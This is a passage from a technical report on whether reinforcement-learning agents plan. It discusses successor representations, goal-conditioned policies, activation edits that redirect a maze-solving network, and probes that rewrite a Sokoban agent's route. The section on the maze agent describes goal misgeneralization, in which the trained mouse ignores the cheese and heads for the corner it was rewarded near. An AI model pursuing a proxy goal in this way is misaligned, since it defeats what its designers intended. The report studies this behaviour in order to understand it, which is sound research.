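M(s,:) is the row for s, 1_s is a row with a 1 for s and zeros elsewhere, and α is the learning rate. Each move from s to s′ shifts the row for s toward 1_s plus the discounted row for s′. If the left room's entry for the cellar starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the first trip into the cellar raises it to 0.45, the second to 0.675, and further trips bring it closer to 0.9.

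Russek and colleagues simulated an agent with successor representations in a version of Tolman's latent learning task. The agent first wandered through a maze without reward. They then repeatedly placed it directly at a rewarded location. When they returned it to the start, it immediately took the shortest path to the reward. A simpler agent that stored only the value of each location and could look one step ahead had learned nothing about the path. Researchers still use successor representations to explain latent learning, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) develops this explanation further.

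Suppose a builder moves the cellar door from the left room to the right room. The stored table still gives 0.9 to the left room and 0 to the right, so the agent goes left and finds no cellar.

An agent that plans would make the same mistake if it hadn't learned about the new door. For a fair comparison, we can add a passage between the hall and each room, and let the agent explore both rooms after the change without entering the passages. The rows for the rooms will adjust, and the right room will now score 0.9. The rows for the passages won't adjust, because each one changes only when the agent walks from that passage. The left passage still scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the right passage 0. Back in the hall, the agent goes left, even though it has walked from the right room into the cellar. An agent that planned would link the right passage to the right room and the right room to the cellar, and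 go right.

Russek and colleagues found the same failure in simulations of a detour task. The agent learned a route, then learned at one spot that a barrier blocked it, but still headed for the barrier from the starting point. They found no parameter settings that let the agent succeed.

Two versions that are more flexible do pass. One stores T and recomputes M before each decision, using M = (I − γT)⁻¹, so a change in the routes takes effect everywhere at once. But T still reflects the agent's past choices. Russek and colleagues trained this agent to go to one reward, then placed a larger one in a part of the maze that its habits led it away from. The agent learned about the larger reward but kept going to the smaller one.

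Goal injection could produce the same failure. If the toy maze agent always turns right at F, a successor table based on its trained behavior predicts no visits to N from F. It also predicts none from the square to the left of F, because the agent would walk back toward R from there. With the goal set to N, the table would therefore give both turns the same value. A successor table can guide an agent to an untrained goal only if the agent's usual behavior sometimes led there, for example while it was exploring.

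The other version replays stored experiences between decisions to update the table, choosing the best action under the new rewards each time. It solved the latent learning task, the detour and the task with the larger reward when it replayed 10,000 steps, but only latent learning when it replayed too few. A researcher testing an animal can therefore limit replay by shortening the rest period between the change and the choice. A network with fixed weights can't rewrite a table stored in those weights, though it might do something similar in its activations.

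### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to test whether people rely on such a table. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, describe the task. Participants saw two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. Suppose that A1, A2, A3 led to 10 points and B1, B2, B3 led to 1. In a second phase the sequences began at the middle images, and one of two things changed:

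- **Changed reward.** A3 now gave 1 point and B3 gave 10.
- **Changed transition.** A2 now led to B3, and B2 led to A3, while the rewards for A3 and B3 stayed the same.

Both changes make B1 the better starting point. Participants, who hadn't seen B1 since the change, then said which first image they preferred. Someone who works through the sequence should adapt equally well to both changes, but someone who relies on a stored successor table should adapt only to the changed reward, because the table still links B1 to B3.

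In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 games each. Their preferences shifted more after a changed reward than after a changed transition (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also shifted far more after a changed transition than in control games where nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). A mixture of the two methods explains both results, but neither method does alone. People also took longer to answer after a changed transition, as they might if they had to do extra work to correct the answer they got from the table.

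The second experiment addressed the possibility that people may just learn new transitions less well than new rewards. People chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and the analysis included 88 of them after excluding 27 who hadn't learned the original routes. The odds that they switched their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after a changed reward as after a change in the available moves. In another condition, a large new reward appeared behind a door that people had learned not to choose. They only had to learn about a reward, but the odds of switching were still about 1.9 times as high after the ordinary reward change as in this condition. Poorer learning of transitions can't explain this second difference, but a stored table can, because its predictions reflect people's old choices.

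Giallanza and colleagues account for the pattern with a model that stores individual episodes, each with the stimulus, its context and the outcome. In a new situation, the model retrieves a weighted average of past episodes, with more weight on the most similar ones. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that people store a successor table. Under either explanation, a person could respond well to a new reward without working through the whole sequence.

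### Policies that generalize across goals

A goal-conditioned policy may also have learned a rule that covers goals it never saw. One version uses a *universal value function*, V(s, g), which estimates how good situation s is when the goal is g. A single neural network learns this function from many goals, then outputs an estimate for any pair of situation and goal. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2015 work of Schaul and colleagues on such functions among the early attempts to solve new combinations of familiar states and goals.

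Suppose each step away from the goal in a corridor multiplies the value by 0.9, and a network has been trained on goals three and five steps away, with values 0.9³ = 0.73 and 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If the network interpolates smoothly between these values, it would return about 0.66 for a goal four steps away. This is almost exactly the correct value, 0.9⁴, though the network hasn't traced any path to get it.

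The successor table is closely related to a universal value function. When r is 1 at a single goal and 0 elsewhere, the value of each state is its table entry for that goal. But all those entries assume the same usual behavior, whereas a universal value function can learn the value of behaving well for each goal separately. An agent that uses a universal value function is therefore less tied to its usual behavior.

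Smooth generalization is likely to go wrong when nearby goals need very different routes. For example, two squares on either side of a long wall are close together on the map, but one may be two steps from the agent and the other twenty. It is an inference that a network would struggle here, and a network that has learned enough about walls might still succeed.

Reaching a new goal may also require combining pieces of different experiences, which researchers call *stitching*. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) note in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that people use the word for several abilities. In the one they study, the agent must get from a state to a goal when no single training path contains both, although each appears separately and the paths together contain enough information to connect them.

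Their example has five numbered states. Some training paths include a step from 2 to 3, and others include a step from 3 to 4, but none goes from 2 to 4, which is what the agent must do in the test. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help, because even infinitely many such paths would never go from 2 to 4.

*Temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in which the agent updates the value of each state from the estimated value of the next, can connect the two pieces. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at state 4, state 3 gets a value of 0.9. State 2 then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although no path ran from 2 to 4. The method connects the pieces during training. When the agent acts, it only picks the action with the highest stored value, so it doesn't plan in the sense Bush and colleagues define.

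Other methods learn by imitation. They take a situation from a recorded path, treat a later state on the same path as the goal, and train the network to copy the action taken in that situation. This training never pairs state 2 with goal 4. Ghugare and colleagues tested two such methods and found that neither could stitch, even with abundant data.

They then added artificial pairs to the training data. Given a path from 2 that ends at 3, their method finds another path that passes near 3 and makes a later state on that second path, such as 4, the new goal. The network trains on state 2 with goal 4 and learns to take the action that leads to 3. Across ten environments, this improved generalization by up to 2.5 times. It also makes it harder to judge whether a pair of state and goal counts as untrained, because the network has trained on the right first step from 2 to 4 even though no one demonstrated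 the whole route.

Ghugare and colleagues found a related problem in a set of standard benchmarks that researchers had used to test stitching. The training data contained pairs of start and goal that were supposed to be unseen, so the team had to build new datasets that left those pairs out.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a cleaner test, in which an agent moves boxes around an open grid. The agent can lift and carry boxes, so it never gets stuck, and the states are simple enough to check which ones it has visited. In the Quarters setting, the agent trains on moving all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, and is tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite one. It could do this with two moves between adjacent quarters, like those it made in training. In the Few-to-Many setting, some boxes are already on their targets during training, but the agent must place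 all of them in the test.

Temporal-difference learning did slightly better than methods that learn only from the total reward of complete runs, but those methods could also stitch. Network size mattered more than the choice of method. Under both approaches, larger networks narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks, which suggests that stitching can come from ordinary generalization that improves with scale.

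Performance in Quarters fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, even with temporal-difference learning. One reason may be that an efficient solution passes through arrangements that never came up in training, such as one box in the middle stage and another already in the final quarter. The agent could also have failed because it cannot combine the two stages. Few-to-Many mostly avoids the problem of unfamiliar arrangements, because the agent can solve the new task using only arrangements it has seen before.

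Recent goal-conditioned policies do well across broad sets of tasks without breaking them into subgoals. In *MSPR*, Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy that succeeded 67% of the time on 12 movement and manipulation tasks where it received the state directly, and 68% of the time on five tasks where it received images. A leading method that uses subgoals scored 54% on the first group but did better than MSPR on the second. These averages cover whole sets of tasks and don't give a success rate for unseen pairs of start and goal.

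MSPR's design is still a practical example of how a network can encode how the world works without using that knowledge to plan, a possibility that Richens and colleagues left open. During training, one part of the network learns to predict the next state, and this shapes how the network represents situations. The policy then takes the represented situation and goal and returns an action without explicitly searching through predicted states.

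### Changing the goal and the routes together

Reaching an untrained goal is evidence that a system isn't using a plain lookup table, but it could still be steering, using a successor table or following a policy that generalizes. Changing the routes as well as the goal makes the test harder for all three.

No experiment described here has compared all these mechanisms in that way, so the predictions below are inferences from the fly circuit, the simulations by Russek and colleagues, and the work on stitching. They assume that the agent has enough information about the new routes, for example from a picture of the maze or from visiting the changed spot.

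| Mechanism | New goal, familiar routes | Old goal, changed routes | New goal, changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized pairings | Fails | Fails where the old action no longer works | Fails |
| Steering by comparison | Succeeds if the way is direct | Succeeds if the way is direct | Fails if the route first leads away from the goal |
| Stored successor table | Succeeds if usual behavior sometimes led there | Fails if the change is several steps away | Fails if the change is several steps away |
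| Successor table recomputed for each decision | Succeeds if usual behavior sometimes led there | Succeeds | Fails if old habits lead away from the goal |
| Generalizing policy | Often succeeds | Succeeds if training varied the routes | Uncertain |
| Planning | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless the route is too long to work out |

Changing only the routes is a weak test for an agent like the one in the toy maze, which met new walls in every training maze. If only the goal changes, an agent could reuse a route it learned while exploring. If both change, the agent can't have stored the whole answer, and the researcher can choose a maze where the correct first move differs from those that simpler mechanisms would produce: the move toward the old goal, the move straight toward the new one, and the move that worked before the routes changed.

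Of the alternatives to planning, a policy that generalizes to new goals is the hardest to rule out. A large network trained on enough goals and layouts might pass every version of this test by producing a good action directly, without predicting where several routes lead. If it makes the same moves as a network that does predict this, the researcher has to look for those predictions inside the network and check whether changing them changes the route.

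## Can a maze-solving network be sent to places where it was never rewarded?

In 2023, Mini and colleagues found that changing a single number out of 32,768 in a maze-solving network often sends the agent to a place where it never earned a reward. This was an early and unusually direct case of goal injection. It is less clear how often the agent arrives and whether it plans its route.

### A mouse with two destinations

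The agent is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese. On each turn, the network receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the whole maze and returns probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for standing still. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer applies the same small filters across its input, so it combines information only from neighboring positions. The network keeps no memory between turns, so it chooses each move using only the current picture.

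Langosco and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and by the end of training it got there nearly every time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. They call this *goal misgeneralization*. They also saw it in a game where a coin always lay at the end of the level during training. After they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and often skipped the coin.

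Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In the rest, it mostly went toward the corner, though it occasionally settled somewhere else. So even before any edit, the network often reaches a familiar target in places where it was never rewarded during training.

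The network's tendency to head for the corner is more than a habit of moving up or right. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that the network still moved up with a probability of over 80%. In another maze, where the way to the corner led left, it moved left with a probability of 96%. They also tested whether the corner might be a stopping point on the way to the cheese. If it were, a mouse that started in the corner should have headed for the cheese, but the probability of a move in that direction was below 10%. Each of these results comes from a single maze.

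How new a target is depends on the size of the maze. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the small ones sit in the middle of a 25×25 grid, surrounded by wall. In a 5×5 maze, the "top-right 5×5 squares" are the whole maze, so training rewarded the mouse at many positions near the middle of the picture as well as in its top-right corner. This affects which targets are new because the network's internal map represents the cheese's position in the picture. The clearest untrained targets are the top-left and bottom-right corners of a large maze.

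### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 *channels*. Each is a 16×16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the picture, so the channels contain 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and inspected the channels by eye. In 11 of them, the positive activations moved with the cheese. The clearest was channel 55, which was positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere.

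To check that these channels affect behavior, they used activation patching, replacing the 11 channels' activations with those recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even though the walls differ. When the cheese is in different places, the network should act as if the cheese were where it was in the other maze.

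Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information. The 40% is a stronger result than the figure alone implies, because a different location doesn't always call for a different turn. Both locations may lie down the same branch, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway.

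A second measurement gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other random channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, the cheese's location mattered only for the channels thought to track it, but the difference was small. Averaging over all squares dilutes a large change at a fork, because most squares are in corridors, where the right move is often the same for either target.

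### Changing one activation

Mini and colleagues chose a point in the maze and set the corresponding cell of channel 55 to +5.5. Real cheese produces a value of around 0.6, so the edit is about nine times as strong as the natural signal. They tuned the edit's size by hand on one maze.

The mouse often went to the chosen area, and in some mazes it ignored cheese in plain view. In a blog post by Mini and colleagues, a similar edit to channel 88 had much the same effect, while one to channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. They also set every cell in channel 55 except the chosen one to the same negative value. This redirected the mouse about as well as editing the chosen cell alone, so the edit can work even if the channel contains no information about the walls or the route.

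Mini and colleagues also applied the same edits to 15 mazes of the same size but with different walls. Some edits worked across these layouts, which a fixed instruction such as "turn left" couldn't explain. Others failed, especially for targets far from the usual path to the top-right corner. In those cases the mouse typically went toward the corner, and in some mazes its most likely path didn't change.

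The failures were more common in some parts of the maze than in others. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, guessed in the comments on the blog post that editing 11 activations would send the mouse to the top-left about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right about 14% of the time. Turner hadn't measured either figure. The two corners are equally far from the diagonal between the start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner, so distance from that diagonal can't explain the difference.

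### A goal or a belief about the cheese?

One commenter on the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation. The commenter argued that if the channel encodes where the cheese is, editing it changes the network's information about the maze, and the mouse goes to the new spot because it was already looking for cheese. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for a part of the network that attracts the mouse to a target, and that the encoded location of the cheese is one component of that part. Another said the cheese channels seem to start different computations, each making the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

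In this report's terms, the activation is a represented goal on either view, because it stands for the target and influences what the mouse does. But the commenter is right that the edit can only give a familiar target a new location, as moving the cheese in the picture would. Such edits couldn't specify the commenter's example, "pet all the cats in the environment", because no location in channel 55 stands for that goal.

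Experiments with steering vectors also suggest that much of the information in these activations is perceptual. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by recording the activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting those from the same maze without it. They then subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse moved. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector had no effect, though it should have made the mouse seek the cheese more if the vector encoded a general desire for it. Subtracting a vector computed in one maze worked in a second maze only when the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. In most of the mazes they examined, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

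Turner described a second vector in *Maze-solving agents* (2023). To make it, the researchers altered a maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right corner, and took the difference between the activations in the altered and original mazes. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the mouse away. When the researchers combined it with the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. These vectors strengthen or weaken the mouse's attraction to destinations it already had, so only the edits to the cheese channels test an untrained goal.

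### What a score of 0.695 means

Mini and colleagues measured success with a score called the *normalized path probability*. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads from the start to any square. If that route has t moves, the score multiplies the probabilities of all the correct moves and takes the t-th root:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × ... × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

This is a geometric mean, a kind of average per step, so near and distant targets can be compared fairly. A mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.8 at every step scores 0.8 however long the route is.

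The team removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every open square in turn, and averaged the scores. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value (+1.0) in each.

Mini and colleagues present the two most useful comparisons, with the unedited network and with real cheese, as heatmaps without averages. The unedited network scores lower than either edit, but it already does well on squares near the usual path to the corner, so part of the 0.647 isn't due to the edit. Placing real cheese on the target square works better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. If a target is stored in several places, editing only some of them will change it only partly. The mouse doesn't always go to real cheese either, so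 real cheese is a fair upper standard for the edit.

A per-step score of 0.695 sounds like success about 70% of the time, but it isn't. If the mouse makes each of 20 moves correctly with probability 0.695, it completes the whole route without a slip with probability

0.695²⁰ ≈ 0.0007,

or less than once in a thousand attempts. With 0.647, the figure is about 0.0002.

The mouse could still arrive much more often than that, because it may be able to recover from a wrong move. If it stood still whenever it didn't make the correct move, it would always reach the target, after about 29 turns on average instead of 20. The 0.695 average also combines easy and hard targets. Suppose half the targets score 0.99 and the other half 0.40. The average is the same, but the mouse now walks straight to the easy targets 82% of the time and almost never to the hard ones, or about 41% of the time overall.

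The score can also be too high. For example, a mouse on a 20-move route with one fork might make the correct move with probability 0.99 everywhere except at the fork, where it turns correctly only 1% of the time. It would reach the target directly in fewer than 1% of attempts, yet score 0.79, well above the average for the 11-channel edit. This happens because the fork, which is the best evidence of where the mouse is heading, is only one of the 20 moves in the score.

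The scores are therefore useful for comparing edits, but they can't be converted into how often the mouse reaches the target. To find that rate, a researcher would need to run the edited mouse and count its arrivals, or report the probability of the correct turn at each divergence point.

### Targets far from the usual path

Retargeting works best near the path the mouse would have taken anyway. With an edit to seven of the channels, the average score was about 0.9 for targets on the path from the start to the top-right corner, but below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that path. At 0.3 per step, the chance of completing a ten-move route without a wrong move is about six in a million.

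The best scores thus come from targets that require little or no change of route. Even a target three steps off the path requires only one unusual turn. Still, when Mini and colleagues compared each score with the unedited network's score for the same square, they found that the edit raised scores on average at every distance from the path.

Scores also fell as the mazes got larger, whether the team edited one, seven or eleven channels. This corrected an early impression from the blog post, where one large maze had seemed easier to control than the smaller ones.

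The mouse may fail to reach distant targets because it can't find the way, or because something else in the network pulls it toward the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 post about the same network, supports the second explanation. It describes channels in the last convolutional layer that act like votes for a direction. In the training region, high activity in channel 121 almost always meant that the cheese was up from the decision square. When the cheese was outside that region, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes where the channel was highly active, but the corner, not the cheese, was usually in that direction.

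In the test that followed, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of size 15×15 and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. Zeroing a channel that pushes the mouse upward could not have taught the network anything about the route, so in at least some of the mazes it must already have had enough information to reach the cheese. If an attempt to redirect the mouse to the bottom-right fails, the cause could likewise be a competing pull toward the top-right corner.

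*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a 2024 post, suggests a simpler explanation for the successes. It examined the network in 15×15 mazes with no inner walls, where cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves nearby but had little effect far away. The cheese's effect on the network's later layers also shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. If the same holds in ordinary mazes, the mouse could be following its usual path to the corner and turning off only when it passes close to the target. That would explain why retargeting weakens away from the path, without the network having to plan the whole route. But mazes without walls are very different from the ones in training. The post also studied real cheese, and an activation nine times stronger than normal might attract the mouse from farther away.

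### Does the mouse work out a route?

The successful redirections are strong evidence against a lookup table. Training never rewarded the mouse in the top-left of a large maze, and each maze has its own walls, so no stored row could contain the route. Steering by comparison, in which the mouse turns toward the target, explains the redirections poorly where the corridors wind. It would be easier to rule out if Mini and colleagues had analyzed forks where the correct turn points toward the target separately from forks where it points away.

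They did find that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helps to predict whether the mouse will reach it, even after controlling for the number of steps between the two. Their statistical model used these two measurements and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. It predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. A planner whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would ignore the straight-line distance to it, because the mouse can't walk through walls.

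This evidence against planning is weak, as team member Peli Grietzer showed in a follow-up analysis, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). The straight-line distance to the cheese and the number of steps to it are closely correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. The evidence that the number of steps matters was stronger. When the team lengthened the route to the cheese by hand and kept the straight-line distances fixed, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn toward the cheese, so the network responds to something about the route itself.

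Another problem with using these statistics to judge planning is that they predict which destination the mouse will choose, whereas planning concerns how it gets there. A mouse could be drawn to cheese that looks close and then plan a perfect route to it. The strongest of the three predictors, the distance between the cheese and the corner, also seems to be about the choice of destination.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network, each with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size, from 1×1 to 15×15. The retargeting scores come from the 5×5 version, but Mini and colleagues repeated the statistical analysis on the versions from 3×3 to 15×15. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the route was longer. The straight-line distance to the cheese had no effect or the opposite effect in four of them. In the two versions with the smallest regions,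 the mouse didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Variety in training seems to matter, since a network can succeed in training without learning to track the cheese if the cheese is only ever in one or two places.

The mazes make planning less necessary because they have no loops. Every fork has exactly one exit that leads to the target, so the mouse never has to choose between a short route and a long one. A network could find the right exit with a simple procedure, such as repeatedly filling in dead ends until a single corridor is left, without comparing possible courses of action. A maze with loops would be a stricter test, especially if the route that looked more direct were longer.

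The network's structure also limits what it could compute after the edit. Trim and Grayston point out that the edited layer comes after eight of the fifteen convolutional layers, so only seven remain. Each passes information only between neighboring cells. Crossing a 25×25 maze from corner to corner takes at least 48 moves, so seven layers are too few to trace such a route square by square, even though each cell in the later layers covers several squares. In the comments on Grietzer's post, a reader asked whether a larger network might learn an explicit search algorithm such as A*. Turner thought search was very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks and basically ruled it out unless the design changed substantially.

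The earlier layers could have done part of the route-finding before the edit takes effect. Trim and Grayston colored the activations of the second convolutional layer by similarity and thought they could see the start of a flood fill, with "mouse goes right" spreading down one path and "mouse goes up" along another. If later layers extended this across the maze, every square would be labeled with the first move that leads to it. The network could then choose an action for any target by using the label on the target's square, and changing the target in channel 55 would change which label it uses. That would be a compact way to predict where each move leads, and it would work for many goals. However, Trim and Grayston call the patterns fuzzy, and they did not test whether changing them changes the mouse's route.

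For now, a policy that generalizes across goals is the simplest explanation for the successes. In training, the network had to choose moves based on the cheese's position and the walls, for many positions and 100,000 mazes. The edit supplies a position from outside the trained range, and the network's learned behavior carries over well near the usual path but poorly far from it. A general route-finder could show the same decline if a tendency to head for the corner overrode it. To tell the two apart, a researcher could first suppress that tendency, for example by silencing channels like 121, and then inject distant targets whose routes begin by leading away from them.

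## Does rewriting a Sokoban agent's plan count as changing its goal?

Mini and colleagues could redirect their maze network, but nobody has shown that the network plans. Researchers do have strong evidence that an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban makes plans, and they can rewrite those plans while it plays, but no published experiment seems to have given it a new goal.

### The game and the agent

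A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent has to get every box onto a target. It can push a box by walking into it, but it can't pull one. A box in a corner is stuck permanently, and a box in the entrance to a corridor can block access to everything behind it. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to work out the route first.

The agent is a *DRC* (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM) network, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory is a stack of grids that match the layout of the board, so each square has its own set of activations. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times to update this memory. The memory carries over from one move to the next, whereas the maze network started afresh on every turn.

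The DRC has no explicit world model and learned from rewards alone. It gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

### Reading the route

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read the agent's future moves from its memory. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. A second probe predicts whether the agent will step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. Each probe has five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never. Its input is only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, so it has 160 weights.

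Both probes did far better than probes trained on the raw picture. This comparison is more informative than it would be for a visible maze tile, because the picture doesn't show where a box will go.

The probes' predictions, when drawn on the board, form connected paths from boxes to targets, and the paths change as the network computes. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few rounds of computation later, the plan had changed to a longer route for the first box.

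The agent also needs more time when it has to look further ahead. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at the far end, and they varied how many steps the agent had to wait before moving. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. A search that spreads back from the end of the corridor would produce this pattern.

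In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and found that it sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When they made it wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. The circles seem to give the network time to improve its plan.

### Rewriting the route

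Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one to test whether the paths guide behavior. In 200 levels, the agent could take either route to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In another 200, three boxes stood next to targets and the agent could push the fourth to a target by either route. Each set contained 25 designs, each in eight rotated and reflected versions.

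The agent normally takes the short route. To make it take the long route instead, the team used the probes' weights as steering vectors. They added the weights for "never" to the activations of squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

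| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though how often varied widely from one set to the next. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can push the agent onto the other one. The probe's vectors still did much better than random ones in every layer. For boxes, the difference was clearest in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

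The team wrote in only the first step of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. But they also blocked the short route with "never" edits. When they left those edits out, the success rate fell, especially for the agent's own route.

Bush and colleagues could also improve the agent's play. The agent solved none of a further 200 levels with a blockable corridor without extra time. Editing its plan at one or two squares near the corridor's entrance could be enough for it to avoid the push that made the level unsolvable and finish the level.

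### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) searched the network's weights for the procedure that produces these paths. The memory they studied has 96 channels, each a grid of activations. They inspected every channel and identified 59 that store planned moves. They call these 59 *path channels*. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

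Suppose that a row has seven squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. In simplified form, the network builds this plan as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets in the picture activate "box right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 6, next to the target.
2. Other weights, called *plan extension kernels*, spread the activation by one square, forward from the box to square 2 and backward from the target to square 5.
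3. The next round activates squares 3 and 4, and the two halves meet.

Separate kernels let a path turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels spread these back along the path, erasing it up to the last fork, where another branch can grow. In one 20×20 level, a path growing backward from the target ran into a wall, shrank back to a fork and took the other branch. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the path remained and the finished plan went through the wall.

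If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The shorter path usually wins because its two halves meet sooner. To test whether length or speed of completion mattered, the team wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, each missing two squares. The network chose the route of length 13 over the one of length 7. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter one. So the agent prefers short routes because it can complete them sooner, although training penalized every step.

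The 2025 study also tested how much the agent depends on its path channels. At each step, the team erased what these 59 channels had stored and let the network recompute them from the latest picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the team did the same to the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

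Whether all this amounts to planning depends mainly on evaluation, the hardest part of Bush and colleagues' definition to meet. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigned values to rival plans and compared them, and they concluded with low confidence that it didn't search in that sense. The 2025 analysis supplied much of the missing evidence. The network represents rival paths at the same time, obstacles weaken the ones that can't work, and the strongest path remains. This evaluation is crude, but it depends on predicted consequences, because the kernels spread activation to the square where a push would put the box. The same structures appeared in four more networks that the team trained independently. The case for planning is much stronger for this network than for the maze network.

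### Changing an action, a route or a target

A researcher can edit this agent at three points, the first of which is its next action. The network gathers its next move into a few dedicated channels. By editing one group of these channels, researchers made the agent take a different move of their choosing in 99.7% of cases. This result doesn't test whether the agent plans, because the researcher supplies the action.

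The second kind of edit changes the route. Editing the path channels for the boxes and the agent changed the next move as intended in 88.1% of cases. Bush and colleagues used a more demanding test, because the agent had to complete the whole long route.

The third is the target, which none of these edits changed. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the fourth box ends up on a target whichever way it goes. A planner that could only connect boxes to the targets marked on the board would pass every one of these tests, since no edit required it to do anything else. The tests show that changing the plan changes what the agent does, but they don't show whether the process that makes the plan would work with a different goal.

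Some evidence suggests that the goal stays in place during a route edit. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues imposed a route for a box during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped, the agent abandoned the rest of their route and took a simpler one to the target. They report that this happened in most cases where they imposed a poor plan.

Edits to a box's direction also tended to fail when the push would have left the box stuck. On difficult levels, these edits worked 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end.

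An agent that still had its old goal would behave in just this way. After a successful goal edit, an agent knocked off its route should instead find another way to the *new* target, as long as the researcher kept that target in place.

### New levels with the old goal

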